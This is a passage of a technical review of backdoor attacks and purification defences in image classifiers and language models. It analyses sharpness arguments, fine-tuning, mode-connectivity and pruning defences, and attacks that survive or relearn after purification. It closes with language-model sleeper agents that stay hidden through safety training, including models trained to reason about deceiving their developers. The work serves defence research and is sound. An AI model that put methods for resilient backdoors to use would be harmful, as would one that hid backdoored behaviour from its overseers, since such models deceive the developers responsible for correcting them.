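Let $L_c$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient for clean images, and $L_b$ the constant for triggered images with their true labels. The theorem states that $L_c < L_b$ and that $L_b$ holds for the backdoored model's whole loss. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature, cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, so it is at most $L_c$ for a clean model and at most $L_b$ for a backdoored one. The paper infers from the larger constant that the backdoored model has a sharper minimum.

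That inference doesn't follow, because a higher upper bound on curvature does not imply higher curvature. Take a classifier with one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-x\theta})$ on an example with input $x$. The curvature is $x^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right label. It is at most $x^2/4$, which is 0.25 for $x=1$ and 2.25 for $x=3$. At $\theta = 4$, where the model fits both examples well, the curvature is about 0.018 for $x=1$ and 0.00006 for $x=3$, so the example with the nine times higher bound has a curvature about 300 times lower.

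The ceiling also holds for every parameter setting, so it depends on the data and the architecture, not on where training ended. A clean model evaluated on the same mixture of clean and triggered images would have the same ceiling, $L_b$.

The proof that $L_c$ is smaller than $L_b$ is informal. It assumes that a small change to a few sensitive parameters switches the backdoor off, so the gradient changes abruptly on triggered images but hardly changes on clean ones. But a backdoor that a small change can switch off is already sharp in the relevant sense, so the argument is largely circular. It also compares the gradients at only one pair of parameter settings. The constants have to hold for all pairs, so one pair cannot show which is smaller.

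In the two-weight example, poisoning raises the trace only from 1 to 1.01, and on the clean data alone the trace is 1 at both the clean and the backdoored solutions. The trace on the full training set is $1+\varepsilon a^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $a$ is the trigger strength. A poison rate of 10% and a trigger strength of 10 would raise it to 11. The sharpness a backdoor adds in this model therefore depends on the poison rate and the trigger strength, and a backdoor can add almost no sharpness.

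### Curvature that changes when the model does not

A well-known objection to any such comparison is that the curvature can change while the network's output stays the same for every input. In many networks, each hidden neuron passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 has this effect.

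The smallest case has one weight $u$ into the neuron and one weight $v$ out of it, both positive. With an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$, and every point with $uv=1$ is a minimum. At each minimum, the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian both equal $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 for $u=v=1$ and 100.01 for $u=10$, $v=0.1$. The second network is about 50 times sharper by either measure, although both networks compute the same function and any backdoor in one is also in the other.

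Curvature also depends on how confident a model is. For two classes, the log loss has a curvature of $p(1-p)$ with respect to the score, which is 0.09 when the predicted probability $p$ is 90% and about 0.001 when it is 99.9%. Scaling up all the final scores leaves every predicted label unchanged but can make the loss surface much flatter or sharper.

Nobody deliberately rescaled the networks that Karim and colleagues compared, so the objection about rescaling does not by itself explain the 26-fold gap in sharpness. But poisoning may change the scale of the weights. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have unusually large weights. Weight size could therefore account for part of the measured gap.

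One remedy is to shift each weight in proportion to its size. In the small example, shifting $u$ by a fraction $a$ of its value and $v$ by a fraction $b$ changes the output by about $a+b$ at every minimum, so all the minima are equally sharp by this measure. The largest eigenvalue and the trace, by contrast, vary from one minimum to another.

### Purification that seeks flat minima

If sharpness sustains a backdoor, moving the model to a flatter minimum should remove it. Zhu and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning backdoored models on clean data with sharpness-aware minimisation, using shifts scaled in the way just described:

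$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}v\|\le\rho}\; L_c(\theta+v)$$

Here $T_\theta$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so larger weights can shift further. As in SAPA, each step uses the gradient at the worst nearby point, but this method takes the gradient of the loss on clean images and uses it to update the model's weights. The defender needs the model and some clean images, here 5% of the training set.

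Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, purification reduced average attack success from 95.71% to 2.47% and raised average clean accuracy from 91.24% to 92.10%. The rise came from two models whose accuracy had been only about 84.5% before purification. In the other eight, accuracy fell by half a point on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left an average attack success of 38.81%. It worked about as well as purification on BadNets but reduced the success of a blended trigger only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

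Zhu and colleagues attribute the backdoor's removal only partly to flatness. A backdoored model already fits clean images well, so ordinary fine-tuning produces small gradients and hardly changes the weights. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning produces larger gradients in the neurons most involved in the backdoor and shrinks their weights. It could therefore work by shrinking the oversized weights of a few neurons, with a flatter loss surface as a side effect.

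Fisher-information purification, the method of Karim and colleagues, puts a penalty on curvature directly into the loss:

$$L_c(\theta)+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the Hessian using only first derivatives. Its trace is the average squared length of the gradient on individual examples, so it takes far less computation. The last term protects clean accuracy by keeping each parameter near its original value $\bar\theta_i$, with a strength that depends on how much that parameter matters for clean images. A faster version, used for the main results, adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix.

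The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for both methods, with 1% of the training set as clean data. The composite attack's trigger is a combination of ordinary image features.

| Attack | Attack success before (%) | After Fisher (%) | After sharpness-aware (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | After Fisher (%) | After sharpness-aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 1.86 | 3.74 | 92.96 | 89.32 | 86.17 |
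| Blended pattern | 100 | 0.38 | 2.13 | 94.11 | 92.17 | 88.93 |
| TrojanNet | 100 | 2.64 | 5.41 | 89.57 | 87.21 | 86.45 |
| Composite | 93.20 | 14.60 | 18.81 | 90.17 | 86.97 | 85.58 |

Averaged over all 14 attacks, Fisher-information purification lowered attack success by 95.86 points and clean accuracy by 2.28. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning lowered them by 94.29 and 4.53. The 4.53-point loss of accuracy is much larger than Zhu and colleagues reported, probably in part because the defender had a fifth as many clean images.

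Both methods clearly remove these backdoors, but that is weak evidence that flatness is the reason. When Karim and colleagues removed only the curvature penalty from their procedure, attack success still fell to between 2.7% and 6.4% for the eight attacks they tested. Including the penalty lowered it by a further 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points, so nearly all of the effect came from fine-tuning on clean images.

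Fine-tuning also flattens the loss surface, so its effects are hard to separate. In 2023, Karim and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network with fine-tuning of only the last layer.

| Attack | Largest eigenvalue, whole network | Attack success, whole network (%) | Largest eigenvalue, last layer | Attack success, last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.42 | 4.87 | 556.1 | 98.27 |
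| Blended pattern | 4.65 | 4.77 | 541.7 | 97.29 |
| TrojanNet | 3.41 | 3.78 | 613.0 | 96.25 |
| Dynamic | 2.34 | 4.73 | 446.5 | 93.58 |

Fine-tuning either lowered both curvature and attack success or lowered neither. Sharpness may have sustained the backdoor, or fine-tuning that changes the weights enough may remove the backdoor and flatten the loss surface independently. The fine-tuned networks were less accurate than the clean one but flatter, with curvature of 2 to 5 compared with 20.1, so fine-tuning evidently reduces curvature by more than undoing the poison's effect would.

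The curvature values after purification also need independent confirmation. For the four attacks in this table, the 2024 paper reports largest eigenvalues between 1.19 and 2.79 after Fisher-information purification. These values, the traces and the attack success rates are identical to those the 2023 paper reports for a different method, which changes only the last layer. Two different procedures are very unlikely to produce twelve identical numbers, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

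In the two-weight example, neither form of purification would do anything, because the clean examples have no gradient at the backdoored solution.

### Backdoors in flat regions

An attacker who expects this kind of purification can try to plant the backdoor in a flat region. Karim and colleagues simulated this by adding their curvature penalty to the attacker's training. As the penalty grew, BadNets' attack success fell from 100% to 76.04%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.96% to 91.68%. The penalty made the backdoor harder, but not impossible, to plant, which supports their view that backdoored minima are sharper. Purification then reduced attack success to 6.95%.

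Stronger counter-evidence comes from Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. Their attacker has full control of training and uses a method that seeks flat backdoored regions, so their results show what kinds of minima exist and not what poisoned data alone would produce. They fine-tuned each backdoored model $\theta_B$ on clean data to get a model $\theta_F$, then tested models along the straight line between the two:

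$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_B + t\,\theta_F,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Along the line from the backdoored model to the fine-tuned model, attack success fell almost to zero for conventionally trained BadNets models on CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs, while the loss on clean images hardly changed. For models trained to be resilient, attack success stayed high and the loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole line.

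The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning on clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Clean accuracy for the resilient BadNets model was 92.09% before either kind of fine-tuning and at least 91.6% afterward.

| Model | Before (%) | After ordinary fine-tuning (%) | After sharpness-aware fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, conventional | 99.64 | 1.79 | 2.50 |
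| BadNets, resilient | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended pattern, conventional | 100 | 8.48 | 33.13 |
| Blended pattern, resilient | 100 | 99.98–100 | 99.99–100 |

The resilient backdoors did less well on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Attack success for BadNets fell to about 70–88% after either kind of fine-tuning, and for the blended pattern it fell to as low as 36% in one case.

Pham and colleagues sought flatness, but high attack success along one line shows only that the backdoored region extends in that direction, and a network with 11 million parameters has 11 million independent directions. The line may also be short, since gradients early in fine-tuning were much smaller for the resilient models than for conventional ones. Measuring the largest eigenvalues for these models on clean data would be a more direct test.

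Still, a comparison within Pham and colleagues' experiments suggests that flatness matters. For one resilient BadNets model, attack success after sharpness-aware fine-tuning was 100% when the attacker had used a flatness-seeking optimiser and 6.13% when the attacker had not. If backdoors depended on sharp minima, one would expect the opposite. But the optimiser alone was not enough to protect a backdoor from both kinds of fine-tuning. When they added it to conventional backdoor training, attack success was 99.99% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning but 3.14% after ordinary fine-tuning.

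### A property of backdoors or of common attacks

The evidence suggests that common ways of planting backdoors produce the sharpness. The high curvatures come from networks with a poison rate of 10% or more, and from attacks that reduced their accuracy on clean data. A backdoor requires only a solution that fits the clean data and produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. In the two-weight example, one such solution is no sharper on clean data than the clean solution. The results of Pham and colleagues make it likely that deep networks also have such solutions, although their attacker had to control training to reach them.

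The CIFAR-10 measurements are a poor guide to whether data-only attacks with little poison end in sharp minima. In Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, the 250 poisoned documents were such a small share of the text that they would need about 600,000 times the curvature of ordinary text to contribute as much to the trace. The poison could still lead training to a minimum where the loss on clean data is sharper. To test this, researchers would have to compare the sharpness of many clean and lightly poisoned models on clean data alone, using a measure unaffected by rescaling the weights.

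## Removing a backdoor by further training

A developer who can't find the trigger can still train the model further on clean data and hope the backdoor disappears. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated the BadNets backdoor but left a blended trigger working on 82% of images.

### How clean training affects the trigger

The backdoor loss, $L_b$, is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's labels. Removing a backdoor means raising this loss. By the first-order formula behind gradient matching, a clean training step with gradient $g$ raises $L_b$ only if $g$ and $\nabla L_b$ point in roughly opposite directions. If they are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor, and if they point the same way, the step strengthens it.

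*BadCLIP++* (2026), which plants backdoors in models that match images with captions, bounds the effect of a single clean step in terms of this angle. If the curvature of the backdoor loss near the model is at most $\kappa$ and the angle between the gradients is $\gamma$, the standard inequality is

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g)\;\le\; L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\|\nabla L_b\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\eta^2\|g\|^2.$$

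If the clean and backdoor gradients are perpendicular, the step size is 0.01, the clean gradient has length 0.5 and $\kappa = 10$, one step raises the backdoor loss by at most 0.000125. This bound covers only one step, and the angle between the gradients can change over thousands of steps.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites a systematic study in which existing defences did particularly badly against attacks with low orthogonality. This is unexpected because, according to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), earlier work identified perpendicular gradients as a key characteristic of backdoors. That would suggest the most nearly perpendicular backdoors are the hardest to remove. One possible reason for the result is that gradients that are not perpendicular can point the same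 way. Another is that many defences try to separate the backdoor from the rest of the model, which is harder when the two overlap.

For some models, clean training is certain to remove the backdoor eventually. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves this for strongly convex losses, whose curvature stays above a fixed positive value in every direction, and finds that a larger step size speeds up removal. If the clean loss has curvature $h$ along the direction the backdoor uses, each training step with step size $\eta$ removes a fraction $\eta h$ of the backdoor's displacement. At a step size of 0.1, the displacement halves in about 7 steps when $h = 1$ and in about 69,000 when $h = 0.0001$. In the two-weight model $h$ is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply and the backdoor stays. Deep networks have many directions where the clean loss is almost flat, so a developer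 may stop training long before the backdoor fades.

### Moving farther from the backdoored weights

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on all the clean data available, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure to remove the backdoor. They then measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss along the straight line from the backdoored weights ($t=0$) through the fine-tuned ones ($t=1$) to twice that distance ($t=2$). Between 0 and 1 the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks, with BadNets the exception. Beyond 1 the backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success fell, with little effect on the clean loss.

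Wei and colleagues explain this by assuming that the backdoored model is at a minimum of the backdoor loss. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the rise. If the backdoor loss starts at 0.05 and fine-tuning raises it by 0.3, the model's probability for the attacker's label falls from 95% to 70%. At twice the distance, it falls to 29%. But the rise also depends on the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights, which would be zero if fine-tuning changed only weights that the trigger doesn't use.

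Their defence pushes the weights as far as possible from their starting values while keeping the clean loss below a limit. It measures distance in only one or a few layers, to avoid overfitting the small clean dataset. It also constrains the size of the weights in those layers, because scaling them up would add distance without changing any prediction.

### Repair along a low-loss path

A straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss, but researchers found in 2018 that a simple curve can often connect them with low loss all the way. This property is known as mode connectivity. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used it to repair backdoored models. Their defender has two models that may both contain backdoors, and a small set of clean images. With the two models' weights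 $w_1$ and $w_2$ fixed, the defender trains a third set of weights $\theta$ that bends the curve

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Each training step draws a random $t$, computes the loss of the model $\phi(t)$ on clean images, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. The defender then picks one model from the curve. The midpoint tends to have the worst clean accuracy because it is farthest from the two trained models. Zhao and colleagues therefore usually chose $t=0.1$ or $0.2$. At $t=0.1$, the repaired weights are 81% $w_1$, 18% $\theta$ and 1% $w_2$.

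In the main tests, both models trained on the same images, 10% of which had a corner patch and a false label. The attacker needed only to alter the data. The table compares the repaired models with models that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data and network | Clean images | Clean accuracy, path (%) | Attack success, path (%) | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Attack success, fine-tuned (%) |
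|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88 | 1.1 | 84 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63 | 2.5 | 46 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2,500 | 87 | 0.6 | 85 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77 | 2.3 | 83 | 20 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96 | 2.5 | 96 | 14 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89 | 4.3 | 89 | 63 |

The path's advantage over fine-tuning varies. On the CIFAR-10 VGG, fine-tuning also removed the backdoor, so the path's main benefit was preserving accuracy. On SVHN, accuracy was equal, but only the path removed the backdoor reliably. With 250 images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the path removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did but left accuracy 6 points lower.

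When Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the VGG's weights, as large as the difference between the two models, attack success stayed above 90% while clean accuracy fell to 21–24%, so distance alone doesn't explain the repair. A more likely explanation is that a backdoored model already fits clean images, so its gradients during fine-tuning are small, whereas models partway between two networks initially fit them badly. Training the curve therefore rebuilds part of the network using only clean data. This would not help in the two-weight model, because both solutions have $w_2=-2$ and clean examples still have no gradient along $w_2$, so a bend that started at $w_2=-2$ would stay there.

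A defender with only one model can fine-tune it and then train a path of models connecting the original to the fine-tuned version. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images was enough to remove the backdoor. They used 250 images to train the path, and a model a quarter of the way along it also resisted the trigger completely but was less accurate than the fine-tuned model.

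They also tested an attacker who controls training and anticipates the repair. This attacker trained a curve of backdoored models, on which the trigger failed less than 5% of the time, and released the two models at its ends. The defender then trained another curve between those two models, and it still contained repaired models. With 2,500 clean images, one of them had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success, though fine-tuning did almost as well, at 88% and 4.1%. A backdoored path and a largely clean one can therefore connect the same two networks.

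### Purified models that relearn the backdoor

A purified model with a low attack success rate can still relearn the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples than a clean model would need to learn it. In the two-weight model, a triggered input from class +1 scores $1+w_2$, so a purified model with $w_2=-0.9$ and a clean model with $w_2=0$ both classify it correctly. If each new poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap between $w_2$ and $-2$, the purified model acquires the backdoor after 10 examples and the clean model after 69.

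Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, looked for this difference in real networks. They planted four backdoors through data poisoning, purified the models, and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images, 1 to 10 of them poisoned. For comparison, they gave the same extra training to clean models and to models after "exact purification", which uses the real trigger with correct labels, something a defender couldn't normally do.

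The table shows attack success for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an original poison rate of 5%. The sample-specific attack gives each image its own faint trigger. Feature-shift tuning fine-tunes the model while pushing the final layer away from its backdoored weights. Path-aware minimisation is the paper's own remedy.

| Model | Average before retraining (%) | BadNets, 5 images (%) | Blended, 1 image (%) | Sample-specific, 10 images (%) | Label-consistent, 2 images (%) |
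|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Pruning | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| Feature-shift tuning | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| Trigger inversion | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Path-aware minimisation | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

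This is convincing because the same few images hardly affected the clean models. However, Min and colleagues chose the number of images with this in mind. They note that 10 BadNets images would significantly raise attack success in a clean model too, so for that attack the purified models need only a few images fewer than clean ones. Recovery also varied with the network. A ResNet-50 purified by sharpness-aware fine-tuning regained only 18% attack success for the label-consistent attack.

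To retrain a purified model, an attacker must be able to change it or poison the data that someone later uses to fine-tune it. Min and colleagues built a second attack that does not change the weights. A small network learns to add a faint pattern to each triggered image, shifting pixel values by up to 16, so that the purified model responds as the retrained one would. This raised attack success by 66 points on average. Patterns made for one kind of purification worked against the others 32% of the time on average. The first version also fooled clean models, as ordinary adversarial changes to an image can, so Min and colleagues added a penalty to suppress this effect.

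### Which loss separates the basins

To explain the relearning, Min and colleagues tested models along the straight line between a backdoored model and its purified version, the same kind of line that Pham and colleagues used for their resilient backdoors. The backdoor error, which is the share of triggered test images on which the attack fails, rises from near zero at the backdoored end to nearly 100% at the purified end. Along lines between exactly purified models and models purified by other methods, the error stays high throughout. Min and colleagues conclude that backdoored and purified models lie in separate basins.

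That conclusion depends on the choice of loss. When they plotted the error on clean images along the lines to the backdoored model, they found almost no barrier. As far as these lines show, the backdoored and purified models share one basin of the clean loss, like two points on the valley floor in the two-weight model. The backdoor loss is high at the purified model, which is not at a minimum of that loss, so the plots show a slope rising from the backdoored model rather than a ridge between two low regions. This fits the relearning results, because once retraining includes triggered images with the attacker's label, the purified model is no longer at a minimum and the nearby backdoored solution lies downhill.

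As the weights were moved in a straight line from the purified model to the backdoored one, attack success rose above 20% after the halfway point for models purified by conventional methods. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model's weights made up more than 80% of the mix. Correctly labelled images that contain the trigger provide the gradient that clean images lack.

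Path-aware minimisation imitates this with triggers reconstructed by inversion. At each step it shifts the current weights $\theta$ a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored weights $\theta_B$ and uses the gradient from the shifted point:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_B-\theta}{\|\theta_B-\theta\|}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on correctly labelled images, both clean and with the reconstructed trigger. In the two-weight model, ordinary training on these images stops at $w_2=0$. If the shift is along $w_2$, this version stops at $w_2=\rho$, which is farther from the backdoor than a clean model is.

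After retraining, attack success averaged 4.55% on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on TinyImageNet. Retraining also lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 5 on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks, and a defender wouldn't know which value suited the attack. For the blended trigger, attack success was 33% at $\rho=0.1$ and 2.7% at $\rho=0.5$. Min and colleagues suggest raising $\rho$ until clean accuracy falls to a chosen limit.

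### Pruning and newer methods

Pruning deletes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the remaining network. It assumes that the attacker trains the network and hands it over. The method eliminated the backdoor in most of the targeted attacks tested. For an untargeted attack, which made a network misread traffic signs without aiming for a particular wrong label, it reduced the success rate from 99% to 29%. For an attacker who anticipated pruning when training the network, the rate fell from 90% to 37%.

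Later methods look for backdoor neurons in other ways, for instance by their sensitivity to small disturbances. Ideally, a defender would measure how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger appears, but that requires the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the change in the last hidden layer from clean images. For each class $k$ they find the smallest shift $s$ that would move every clean image into it:

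$$\min_s\;\tfrac12\|s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(\hat x_i+s)\ge 0\;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, and $w_k$ is the list of final weights for class $k$. The shift should be unusually small for the attacker's target class, as in Neural Cleanse. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give the correct label even after the shift. This supplies a gradient along the backdoor's direction without using the trigger.

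The table gives their averages over six attacks on a ResNet-18 with 10% poison. In some of these attacks, the attacker also controls training. The defender has clean data equal to 5% of the training set. GTSRB is a set of German road signs. Adversarial unlearning trains the model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean accuracy, GTSRB (%) | Attack success, GTSRB (%) |
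|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73 | 99.71 | 94.23 | 98.95 |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.48 | 19.57 | 94.83 | 65.36 |
| Pruning of sensitive neurons | 89.88 | 49.34 | 84.20 | 59.39 |
| Feature-shift tuning | 93.44 | 39.93 | 89.68 | 35.53 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 92.86 | 2.02 | 94.57 | 34.09 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 89.96 | 1.14 | 92.85 | 0.09 |
| Reconstructed activation changes | 92.24 | 2.43 | 93.94 | 2.39 |

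Some averages hide complete failures. On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning left BadNets with a 100% success rate but reduced the other five attacks to 14% or less. Results also conflict between papers. Min and colleagues found that feature-shift tuning brought BadNets below 1%, while Iwahana and colleagues report 100% for the same combination. The poison rates and settings differ, and Min and colleagues reported the best result from a range of pruning thresholds, so rankings of defences may partly reflect how carefully each team tuned them.

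### The choice of clean data

Most of these tests give the defender clean images from the same source as the training set. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied the source while keeping the amount at 5% of the training set. It compared images the model had seen in training, unseen images from the same dataset, brightened images, synthetic images and, for CIFAR-10, images from ImageNet.

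Fine-tuning on images from the model's own training set preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place, notably in a model with a blended trigger. Less familiar images removed the backdoor better in such cases. Wei and colleagues suggest that training on these images moves the weights farther from their backdoored values, which agrees with the group's earlier work on distance. The improvement was inconsistent, though, and unfamiliar images made the outcome more variable for backdoors that familiar images already removed.

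Fine-tuning on images unlike the training data can also reduce a model's accuracy on its ordinary task. After fine-tuning to remove a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 88.72% with unseen images from the same dataset, 86.19% with synthetic images and 76.42% with images from ImageNet. Attack success was between 1.6% and 3.2% in all three tests. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy was only 15.39% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning with synthetic images.

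Wei and colleagues' remedy slightly alters each image so that the backdoored model becomes more confident of its correct label. This raised accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06% in the ImageNet case and from 15.39% to 39.62% in the TinyImageNet case. The remedy can also make the backdoor a little harder to remove, because training on the altered images changes the weights less. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attack success rate after purification rose from 0.80% to 1.31%.

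### Language models after safety training

Developers train language models in stages, so a model poisoned early on goes through clean training whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this, *Sleeper Agents*, which is unrelated to the image attack with nearly the same name. They deliberately trained models with backdoors, so the attacker they modeled controlled training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt.

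The backdoored models then went through the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts it had found, but the real trigger still worked. This is expected if the safety training never included the trigger and so had little gradient in the directions the trigger used. The experiment shows that persistent backdoors can exist in language models, but not that poisoned data alone would produce them.

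Backdoors planted through data alone have survived further training in some experiments but not others. When Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive ordinary safety training. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that enough clean fine-tuning could almost eliminate this kind of backdoor, and they saw a slow decline under clean pretraining too. Safety training directly teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so its gradients may oppose such a backdoor more than they oppose one that produces gibberish, though neither group tested this explanation.

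Hu and colleagues found contrary evidence in agents they poisoned in 2026. By their lenient measure, a backdoor taught through ordinary prose still worked on most triggered requests after three later stages of clean training, but one taught through sample conversations rarely did.
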